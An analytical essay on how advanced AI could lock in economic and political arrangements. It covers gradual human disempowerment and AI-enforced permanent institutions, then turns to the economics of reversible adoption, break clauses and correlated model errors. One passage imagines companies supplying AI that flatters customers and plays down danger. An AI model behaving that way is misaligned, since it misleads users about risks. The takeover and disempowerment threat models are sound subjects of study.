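States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what could happen. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may protect people.

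Kulveit and colleagues warn that a remedy in one system can weaken another, so the systems may not keep each other in check. Suppose AI cuts wages, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. If the government also regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more control over the government would help with that, but it would leave policy more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

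Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people may be richer than today but decide less and less, like the group that saved half its income. If it is absolute, AI activities outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment could feel like success for a long time. In one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

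This drift could start well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Competition will favour those teams if they work more efficiently, even if their results reflect human values less well. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make those jobs harder to return to people.

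Little of this has happened yet, and in mid-2026 most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The argument is a forecast of what would happen once AI can replace most work, and the oil states are the closest thing to a test of it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything they earn above that. People with money would also decide which films, news and companions succeed, even if AI made them all.

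On this view, power would become concentrated in a small group. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could all lose control if their AI told them the truth, because they would see the danger coming and have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful technical alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

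Jan Kulveit answered that owners' income depends on a state that protects their property, so the argument relies more on the state just as the state needs people less. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. But wages limit the damage if that protection fails, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on.

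Kulveit also doubted that formal authority would guarantee real power, since much of British government still happens in the king's name though he has little power. In his view, AI systems inside a ministry or company will serve the institution, and the people nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it does. A critic pointed out that kings didn't give up their power quietly: Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate. The example therefore supports the claim that formal and real power can separate, but not the claim that the people losing power would fail to notice.

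Even if Davidson is right, most people could still be badly off. The oven maker's shareholders might keep control of the company and its profits while its former inspectors had neither wages nor shares. Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone seizing power. He objects to the claim that everyone would lose power, which offers little reassurance about the welfare of ordinary workers.

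He also thinks society could respond to the problems as they appear, with far better AI to help. That is more convincing for visible harms, such as falling wages, than for losing the skills or bargaining power people would need to respond. And in the most worrying version he could construct, customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and companies compete to supply it.

### Would people put up with it?

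*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises such scenarios for modelling only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, strike, sabotage machines and vote governments out. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Film and television writers have already gone on strike over AI.

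Jedlička expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies, and the United States has left more to the industry. Countries are therefore less likely to all slide into the same condition than *Gradual Disempowerment* implies. People may also act before very advanced AI arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of such AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development.

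The American votes against data centres in November 2026 fit this account, because people who had lost little to AI so far still voted to restrict it. However, their votes limited only the buildings. The machine-breakers are also imperfect evidence, since Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make protest much less effective. Jedlička fairly considers this treatment of conflict too brief, though neither paper estimates whether people would organise faster than governments could automate their security forces. Jedlička does establish that a smooth, unopposed decline is only one of many possible futures, and probably not the most likely one.

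### How AI could preserve an institution

Institutions usually change in the end because leaders die, successors disagree, subordinates disobey or foreigners invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They focus on what such AI would make possible and say little about how likely that outcome is.

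An institution would first have to preserve its purpose. Written constitutions leave gaps, but an AI could store a detailed understanding of what the founders wanted and apply it to new cases. Computers can also protect stored information from random damage by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, the vote is wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in 80 million with nine. This works only if the errors are independent, and it would also preserve any mistake in the original purpose.

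The AI systems that carry out the purpose might change as they learn. To guard against this, the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original AI whenever a hard question came up, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also give several copies different briefings and compare their answers. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every source of drift, and nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI a chosen goal reliably.

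The institution would also need protection from enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years. It could keep copies in many places, watch for anyone building a rival force, and rely on AI systems that would never join a coup. If it gave up growth and new technology, it could avoid many of the changes that unsettle societies.

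The philosopher William MacAskill extends the case in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A single world power isn't essential, because two countries could give their armed forces AI systems that enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave behind AI copies of themselves. People might design their successors, human or artificial, to share their values, and a dictator whose subjects were all designed to be loyal would have little need for police. People might also alter their own minds to make certain beliefs permanent.

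MacAskill prefers the term "path dependence" because people in power might be able to change course but never want to. The oven maker's harmful shift planner was a small example, since a manager could have cancelled it any Friday. MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. That figure is his personal judgement, and no historical record could confirm it.

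A lasting arrangement could be good. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights and a ban on weapons of mass destruction as things people might want to make permanent. They also describe institutions that resist all changes except those that come from a democratic vote or moral reflection.

### From a costly contract to a permanent arrangement

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose their influence, and they permanently lack any realistic way of getting it back. A company that depends on its data centres meets neither condition. Raising its exit fee wouldn't be enough to make that dependence permanent, because a contract can end in several other ways.

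| What could end the arrangement | A data-centre contract | What permanence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and expiry | Chips last about six years and leases up to 30 | Equipment that renews itself without a human decision |
| A change of mind | The owner can pay to leave, and later managers may want to | Decision-makers whose goals never change |
| A better alternative | A rival can offer cheaper computing | No rival strong enough to matter, or no major inventions left to make |
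| Politics | Governments can tax the site, restrict it or buy it out | Enforcement that people can't overrule |
| Foreign powers | Other countries can develop different systems | A world government, or defences nobody can break |

An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending in any year has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years, the length of Meta's longest leases, but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending in any year would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

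The result changes if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every century, the arrangement has about a 13 per cent chance of never ending. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point without the numbers. An institution could secure itself for a few decades first, then use that time to secure itself for a few centuries. It is therefore important to watch for commitments that give their supporters the means to make the next one harder to undo. Tax breaks and campaign money can do this in a small way, and so could automation that pays for itself, but opponents can still win elections and change the law.

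### What could still break it

Competition drives the Production Web, but it also destroys established companies and governments, so an institution can last for millions of years only if it stops competition or makes it harmless. The arguments for drift and for permanence therefore can't describe the same moment, though they could describe successive stages. Competition would first move control to automated companies, and one group would then grow strong enough to shut out its rivals. Evidence for the first stage would not be evidence for the second.

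New technology has often upset old arrangements. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such disruption would stop once people had invented everything important, or earlier if one coalition was so dominant that no invention could help its opponents. Neither condition is close to holding in production today. AI is getting cheaper so fast that a company that froze its methods in 2026 would soon face rivals with much lower costs.

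Living longer might not help rulers stay in power much either. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most lose power for other reasons, including coups and defeat in war, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The counterargument is that loyal AI forces would prevent coups and a world government would prevent invasion, but it assumes that somebody has already built both.

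Getting there would probably provoke the kind of conflict that Jedlička describes. A government would have to replace its soldiers and officials with machines while those people could still refuse to help, and other countries would have reason to interfere. But Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might instead strengthen the existing order and settle a society's path for good. That risk would grow as governments needed fewer people to put down a revolt.

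## What is gained and lost by keeping choices reversible?

Making early decisions easy to undo is one way to avoid lock-in. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made the case for this in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908, engineers and governments could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

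Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to favour correctable decisions, whose mistakes would show up quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. Four features are signs that a decision will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The 7.6 GW gas-powered site planned in West Texas has all four, while the oven maker's monthly shift planner has none. Smaller units offer more flexibility but usually lose some economies of scale.

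Experience since then has been better than Collingridge feared. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Engineers can estimate a new gas turbine's emissions before it is switched on. The risks of nuclear power and aviation are harder to calculate, but their operators built in backup equipment and strict training. The article's difficult cases are risks that depend on how people behave, and technologies with broad, loosely defined uses. AI in production fits both descriptions. Its effects on workers' skills and bargaining power are much harder to predict than the pollution from its power supply.

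### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose the oven maker can use an AI system for two periods and gain 10 in each. There is a 30 per cent chance that the system will do harm costing 40 in the second period, and the company will learn after the first period whether it will. The company can commit to both periods, wait one period before deciding, or pay 3 extra for a version that it can remove.

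| Choice | First period | Second period, if harmless (70%) | Second period, if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit irreversibly | 10 | 10 | −30 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Use the removable version | 7 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

The removable version is best because the company benefits from it at once and can still avoid the harm. The option value of being able to stop is 9 (a 30 per cent chance of harm multiplied by the 30 that stopping would save), well above the 3 it costs. If the chance of harm were below 10 per cent, the option would be worth less than it costs.

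The philosopher Marvin Croy bases his main criticism of Collingridge on this kind of comparison in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). He points out that nobody can decide how much flexibility to build in without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said people couldn't know early on. Croy's more modest rule is to make sure that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct. He adds that ignorance is rarely complete, since people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars.

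### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In the example, the company learns about the harm whether or not it uses the system. If only use revealed the harm, waiting would be worth nothing, because the company would reach the second period knowing no more than before. It would never start, since a 30 per cent chance of losing 40 outweighs a gain of 10.

The choice between committing and waiting therefore depends on how people learn about harm. If they can learn about it just by waiting, waiting is better once the chance of harm is above a third, but if they can learn only by using the technology, committing is better until the chance reaches a half. Economists disagree about how fast to adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

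In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the chance that there will be a disaster and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls by λμ(1 − μ) a year.

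In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Their formula gives these results:

| Years | Chance of disaster, if none so far | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
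|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is mostly slower in the last column because a technology that improves faster would also do more damage. This holds only when the harm is larger than the benefit. When it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

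The timetable also depends on the two technologies being equally productive at the start, which means that little is lost by delaying adoption early on. If the new one were already 20 per cent more productive, full adoption in the 2.6 per cent case would come after about 35 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so their example supports caution in general but not a delay of any particular length.

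Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. People discover harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. If they can reverse adoption, it is best to adopt fully whenever

μ ≤ (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*),

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the harm per period if AI is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff equation it comes from gives a plus.) With a benefit of 10, a harm of 40 and a weight of 0.9, full adoption makes sense up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 25 per cent. Between the two, society expects to lose in the first period but gains enough from what it learns to make up for it.

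In Gans's model, when people can't reverse adoption, partial use is often best because they can learn from it while the rest of the economy stays free to respond. With the same numbers and a 20 per cent chance of harm, the best level of adoption is about 69 per cent, whereas without learning it would be 100 per cent. If the chance of harm is 27 per cent, the best level is about 45 per cent, whereas without learning it would be zero. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that optimists should slow down when they can't go back, but finds that pessimists may have reason to start adopting.

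Each assumption suits different harms. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines, buildings and other physical products, but says they can miss what happens when many people change their behaviour. The oven maker could learn from a test that its inspection system overlooks cracks, but it would need years of use to find out whether its technicians forget how to inspect an oven themselves.

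That second harm takes both use and time to appear, a possibility that the two earlier models leave out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026, revised June) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. A regulator caps how widely a firm may use a technology at each date and sets later caps based on what people have learned. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it.

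They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm privately knows and however little it cares about harm to others. The firm in their model tends to go too fast because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If it stays below the cap, it has seen bad news or is waiting for more evidence, and its caution helps everyone else too. Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, provided the number of possible levels of use is finite.

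The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how widely firms use the technology and that use never shrinks. It therefore supports slow expansion when exit is impossible, but does not establish how fast to expand when exit is possible but expensive, as it is for most AI in factories today.

### Trying a system on a small scale

A staged rollout applies these ideas by giving a system to a few users first. In the oven maker's case, suppose the harm shows up only in use, and a trial on a tenth of the production lines would be enough to reveal it. Even if the company could never remove the system from those lines, the trial would be worth 7.1, while waiting would be worth nothing. Full commitment would still be worth slightly more, at 8, but if the chance of harm were 40 per cent, the trial would be worth 5.8 and full commitment only 4.

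*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) argues that regulators should sometimes require such trials before deciding whether to allow a full release. It reports that more than 50 financial regulators let firms test products on limited numbers of customers, following an example Britain set in 2015. Similarly, Anthropic voluntarily restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

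A trial delays the benefits for everyone outside it, and a small one may not reveal much. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a trial's chance of producing useful information is (*n*/κ)^α, where *n* is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that would guarantee useful information, and α is below 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10 per cent chance and one with 2,500 has a 50 per cent chance.

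A staged rollout can let regulators stop a technology's expansion, but it can't undo injuries and may not limit the investment, as self-driving taxis show. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company soon took its driverless cars off the road across the country. General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later, after spending more than $10 billion despite the gradual rollout.

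### Contracts and policies that end

A break clause lets a customer leave a contract early on a set date. England's National Health Service has one in its £330 million contract with Palantir, an American software company that supplies a platform for hospital data. In June 2026, the government was reviewing the contract under pressure to leave it when the first term ended in early 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026). *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir* (Constantin, 2026) reports that MPs had called the health service's reliance on the company a weakness.

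In November, ministers decided to keep Palantir's NHS contract until 2029 and to start looking for a replacement in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The contract could have run until 2031, according to The Bear (2026), in *Deep Dive*, a political blog. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) objects in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have ended it sooner and will now pay Palantir for two more years.

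The new timetable allows well over a year to choose a replacement and move to it. If the health service needs that long, it would have had to start in 2025, well before the review, to leave in early 2027. A break clause is therefore of little use unless the customer starts looking for an alternative long before the break date. Suppliers may also charge more for a contract that could end early. And leaving won't recover the fees already paid or the time that hospital staff spent learning the system.

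An expiry date goes further, because the arrangement ends unless somebody renews it. The United States created a tax credit for wind power in 1992 with an end date, which Congress has extended many times. The credit was due to end after 2012, and Congress renewed it only in early January 2013. Developers had rushed to finish before the deadline, so they installed about 13 GW in 2012 but only about 1 GW in 2013, and orders collapsed at the factories that made turbine parts. The deadline didn't affect existing wind farms, which kept the credit for their first ten years. An expiry date on tax breaks for data centres could have the same limits.

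### Keeping another way of working

Contracts that end are useful only if the work can go on without the supplier. In March 2019, hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium maker with about 35,000 employees. Some plants switched to manual operation, with help from retired workers who remembered the old methods, but other production lines had to stop. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

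A company that can't rely on its retired workers has to pay its current staff to practise. If the oven maker's technicians inspected ovens by hand for one shift a month, it would take about 5 per cent of their working time. This would help them keep their skill, but the company would still have too few people to do all the work by hand.

Modular design lets users replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest. IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, are an example. Customers who outgrew an earlier IBM machine often had to rewrite their programs for the next one, but the new models could all run the same software. Other companies soon sold disk drives that plugged into IBM's machines, and in 1975 Amdahl delivered a rival computer that ran the same programs.

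IBM reportedly spent $5 billion on the project. Customers gained a choice of parts but became tied to the common design. IBM still sells mainframes that can run programs written for that design in the 1960s. If the oven maker and its suppliers agreed on an open data format, they could change their inspection or ordering software more easily, but the format would become harder to replace.

A rehearsal shows whether any of these preparations work. The streaming company Netflix, which runs on Amazon's cloud, regularly practises moving all its traffic out of one of Amazon's regions. When part of that cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption, which it credited to the exercises. To be able to move, it has to pay for enough capacity in other regions to take the extra traffic. The exercises prepare Netflix to leave a region, but not to leave Amazon. The oven maker could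 practise running for a day without its AI system and still not know how to manage for a year.

### Rivals and long-term investment

A company that keeps its options open may lose to one that doesn't. Croy accepts that less flexibility can be reasonable when time matters most, as in a race to be first to market. In the earlier example, suppose a rival might take all the oven maker's business in the second period unless the oven maker commits fully. The removable version is still the better choice unless the chance of losing the business is above 86 per cent. But if harmless use were worth 30 in the second period instead of 10, and the loss from harmful use stayed the same, that limit would fall to 29 per cent. So the objection is strongest in markets like Arthur's, where an early lead can decide who gets most of the later sales.

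However, speed and flexibility don't always conflict, as xAI's movable gas turbines showed. A company that waits is much more exposed to competition than one that starts with reversible use, because it earns nothing and learns less about the product.

A bigger obstacle is that the company may not suffer the harm itself. If the cost of 40 falls entirely on workers or neighbours, the oven maker earns 20 by committing and at most 17 with the removable version. It then has no financial reason to pay for the right to stop, even if it has no rival. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem across the economy, where firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early and the most dangerous sectors may be among the first to switch.

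When either side can easily leave a deal, useful investment can also be discouraged. In 1987, the economist Paul Joskow studied about 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American power companies. He found that the two sides signed longer contracts when the deal required investments that would be worth much less with any other partner. For example, a mine built beside one power station is hard to finance if the power company can stop buying next year.

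AI suppliers face a milder version of this problem. Suppose a vendor spends $600,000 adapting its system to the oven maker's plant and recovers $100,000 a year. If the oven maker could leave without a fee after two years, the vendor might lose $400,000, so it would charge more at the start or adapt the system less. An exit fee that starts at $600,000 and falls by $100,000 a year would protect the vendor, much as exit fees can protect a utility's other customers. The oven maker could still leave whenever a better system was worth more to it than the remaining fee. A higher fee would make leaving harder without giving the vendor more reason to invest in the plant.

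## Does keeping several competing systems reduce lock-in?

The right to leave a supplier does little to reduce lock-in if every other supplier sells much the same thing. Keeping several different systems in use can help, but this kind of "diversity" can mean four different arrangements, each of which reduces a different form of lock-in.

| What there is more than one of | Lock-in it can reduce | Lock-in it leaves in place |
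|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A firm's dependence on one vendor's prices, terms and survival | The whole market's commitment to one kind of AI |
| Technical designs | A market that has tipped towards one technology, as in Arthur's model | The cost of replacing one firm's sensors and contracts |
| Ways of organising work | The loss of staff and skills needed to work with less AI | Data-centre leases and power contracts |
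| Countries or regions with different policies | Laws and interest groups that protect one path | Dependence on chips or models that every region buys from the same few firms |

If five vendors offered the oven maker nearly identical models, it could bargain over the price and switch vendors if one went bankrupt. But switching would not help it detect a hairline crack that all five models missed.

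Regional differences have preserved a technical alternative before. Canada kept using heavy-water reactors after most countries had chosen light water, so power companies can still compare two working designs. Jedlička expects political systems to diverge over AI too, but also describes parallel efforts in the United States and China, both partly military. Two rival countries could have different rules and still invest mostly in the same kind of model.

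### Why markets neglect alternatives

Gans summarises several economic models in which markets do too little research on alternatives. In one, published by Daron Acemoglu in 2011, inventors on the leading path can sell their work at once, while those on another path may have to wait until tastes or conditions change. Suppose an engineer improves a low-power AI system that no factory needs while electricity is cheap. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that power prices rise enough to create demand, and a 30 per cent chance that someone else invents a better version. The engineer has about a one in four chance of still owning the best version when buyers appear. The engineer therefore has little reason to start, although society would benefit from the work even if a later inventor got the money.

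In 2017, Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus described a different problem, in which researchers favour quick wins over harder projects because they are racing to be first, and also give too little weight to how many later discoveries a path might make possible. Both arguments support public funding for neglected research, but they don't help a funder choose which neglected path to support.

### When more research on a harmful technology is better

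Gans's model, which also compares taxes, bans and liability, shows why researchers should not always move to an alternative once the leading technology proves harmful.

Two technologies, A and B, suit different industries, and a fixed number of scientists divide their time between them. Each advance in a technology adds 10 units to what the industry it suits best can produce. Suppose A has advanced once, and people have learned by using it that it does 15 units of harm in that industry. B has not yet advanced, so nobody has used it or knows whether it is harmful.

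At its present level, A is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and people should stop using it. Another advance would raise its output to 20 and its net value to 5. A first advance in B would be worth 10 − 15μ on average, where μ is the chance that B does the same harm. A is therefore the better bet when

5 > 10 − 15μ, which is the same as μ > 1/3.

The best division of scientists also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra effort shrinks. The last column shows the case where a path's chance of advancing is the square root of its share of the scientists.

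| Chance that B is harmful | Net value of A after another advance | Expected net value of B after its first advance | Best share of scientists on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 8.5 | 6% |
| 20% | 5 | 7 | 13% |
| 33% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 40% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 97% |

An unregulated market would put about 88 per cent of the scientists on A in every row, because A is ahead and neither firms nor scientists bear the harm. Gans's finding is a good argument against always favouring the alternative, but in this example the market puts too many scientists on A unless the chance that B is harmful is above about 43 per cent.

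The result holds only if the harm stays the same as the technology improves. If harm grew in proportion to output, no advance could turn a loss into a gain. The harm must also be between 10 and 20. Above 20, A would not be worth using even after a second advance, and below 10, it would already be worth using.

More importantly for lock-in, the model has only two periods and lets firms and scientists switch freely between A and B, so a neglected technology never falls decades behind and no firm has to replace equipment or retrain staff. The model therefore leaves out much of an alternative's value, which comes from keeping down the cost of switching. It also adds up gains and harms regardless of who receives them, so an advance that produced more ovens could make the oven maker's AI "worth using" even if the AI injured as many workers as before.

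### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

When many organisations rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can lead to worse decisions even if nothing unusual goes wrong and the algorithm is better than what each organisation used before.

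In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. A recruiter may rank them wrongly, but each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46. The algorithm is therefore slightly more accurate, and it puts the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a recruiter.

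| How the firms rank candidates | Expected value of the two hires |
|---|---|
| Each has its own recruiter | 124.1 |
| One has a recruiter and the other the algorithm | 125.3 |
| Both use the same algorithm | 123.6 |
| Each has its own algorithm, equally accurate but independent | 126.4 |

Each firm hires better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Their hires are then worse in total than if each firm had used its own recruiter, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list rather than use an independent assessment.

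The loss in this example is about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect on individuals can be much larger. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none.

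They also examined more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. Although neither company had announced any connection, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, so a buyer would have gained almost nothing by keeping one as a check on the other.

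Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on one test of reasoning about text, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. On the same test, the figure for people was 5.8. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Having people do part of the work may therefore add more independent judgement than buying another model.

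Buying from different companies helps a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families cut their error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the models' internal signals.

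Larger groups of models have the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 is a small number to rely on. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

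All these tests used questions with agreed answers, and none took place in a factory. Some shared errors may come from badly written questions. The results are good evidence that a second supplier is a weak check on the first, but they aren't evidence against using one to guard against price rises or outages. Similar models are easier to swap, since the same instructions are likely to work on both. But the more alike they are, the less a swap helps when the fault is in the technology itself.

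### Do chips decide which ideas succeed?

Models may resemble one another partly because they run on similar chips. In a 2020 essay, "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out much of the theory of neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran large networks too slowly. Progress sped up around 2012, after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. Companies now design chips for the calculations that neural networks need, so an idea that needs different calculations starts at a disadvantage.

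Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which suggests that more computing power was not the main source. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed.

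Kaplan and Hooker could both be right, because a better algorithm can still depend on the chips everyone already has. Kaplan's statement is about what improved the models that companies built, while Hooker's argument is about which ideas researchers had a fair chance to develop.

How promising a technique looks may also depend on the size of the training run used to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gains in training efficiency came from a few innovations that help much more in large training runs, while the gains from many others varied little with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A technique might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university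 team that tested it on the smaller run would see a 10 per cent gain and might give up. Some unconventional ideas may therefore need very expensive trials before anyone can tell whether they work.

The direction of cause is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were already scaling up. If so, there may be good methods for small computers that few people have looked for. The hardware lottery is a plausible cause of uniformity, but its effect is unmeasured because nobody has developed a rival type of chip, and algorithms to suit it, on anything like the same budget.

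### Open models and shared protocols

Open-weight models protect a company well against dependence on a single supplier, since anyone can alter or maintain them, but they do less to preserve different designs. Many firms build on the same few open models, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's. On the leaderboard where Kim and colleagues could identify each model's base architecture, models that shared an architecture had a rate of identical wrong answers about 8 percentage points higher, other things being equal. A popular open model can therefore reduce the number of designs in use even as it gives companies more suppliers to choose from.

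A downloaded model also stops improving unless somebody keeps working on it. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a model kept for two years could cost up to 170 times as much to run as an equally good new one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers can still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared across the field, though perhaps much more slowly if the leaders keep their discoveries secret.

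Shared protocols, or common rules for exchanging data, make it easier to change models. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and OpenAI and Google later adopted, lets different models use the same tools and databases. Like an open data format, it could spare a new vendor from setting up forty separate connections to the oven maker's suppliers. But a protocol written for today's AI agents might not suit AI systems with a very different design.

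### What a second system costs

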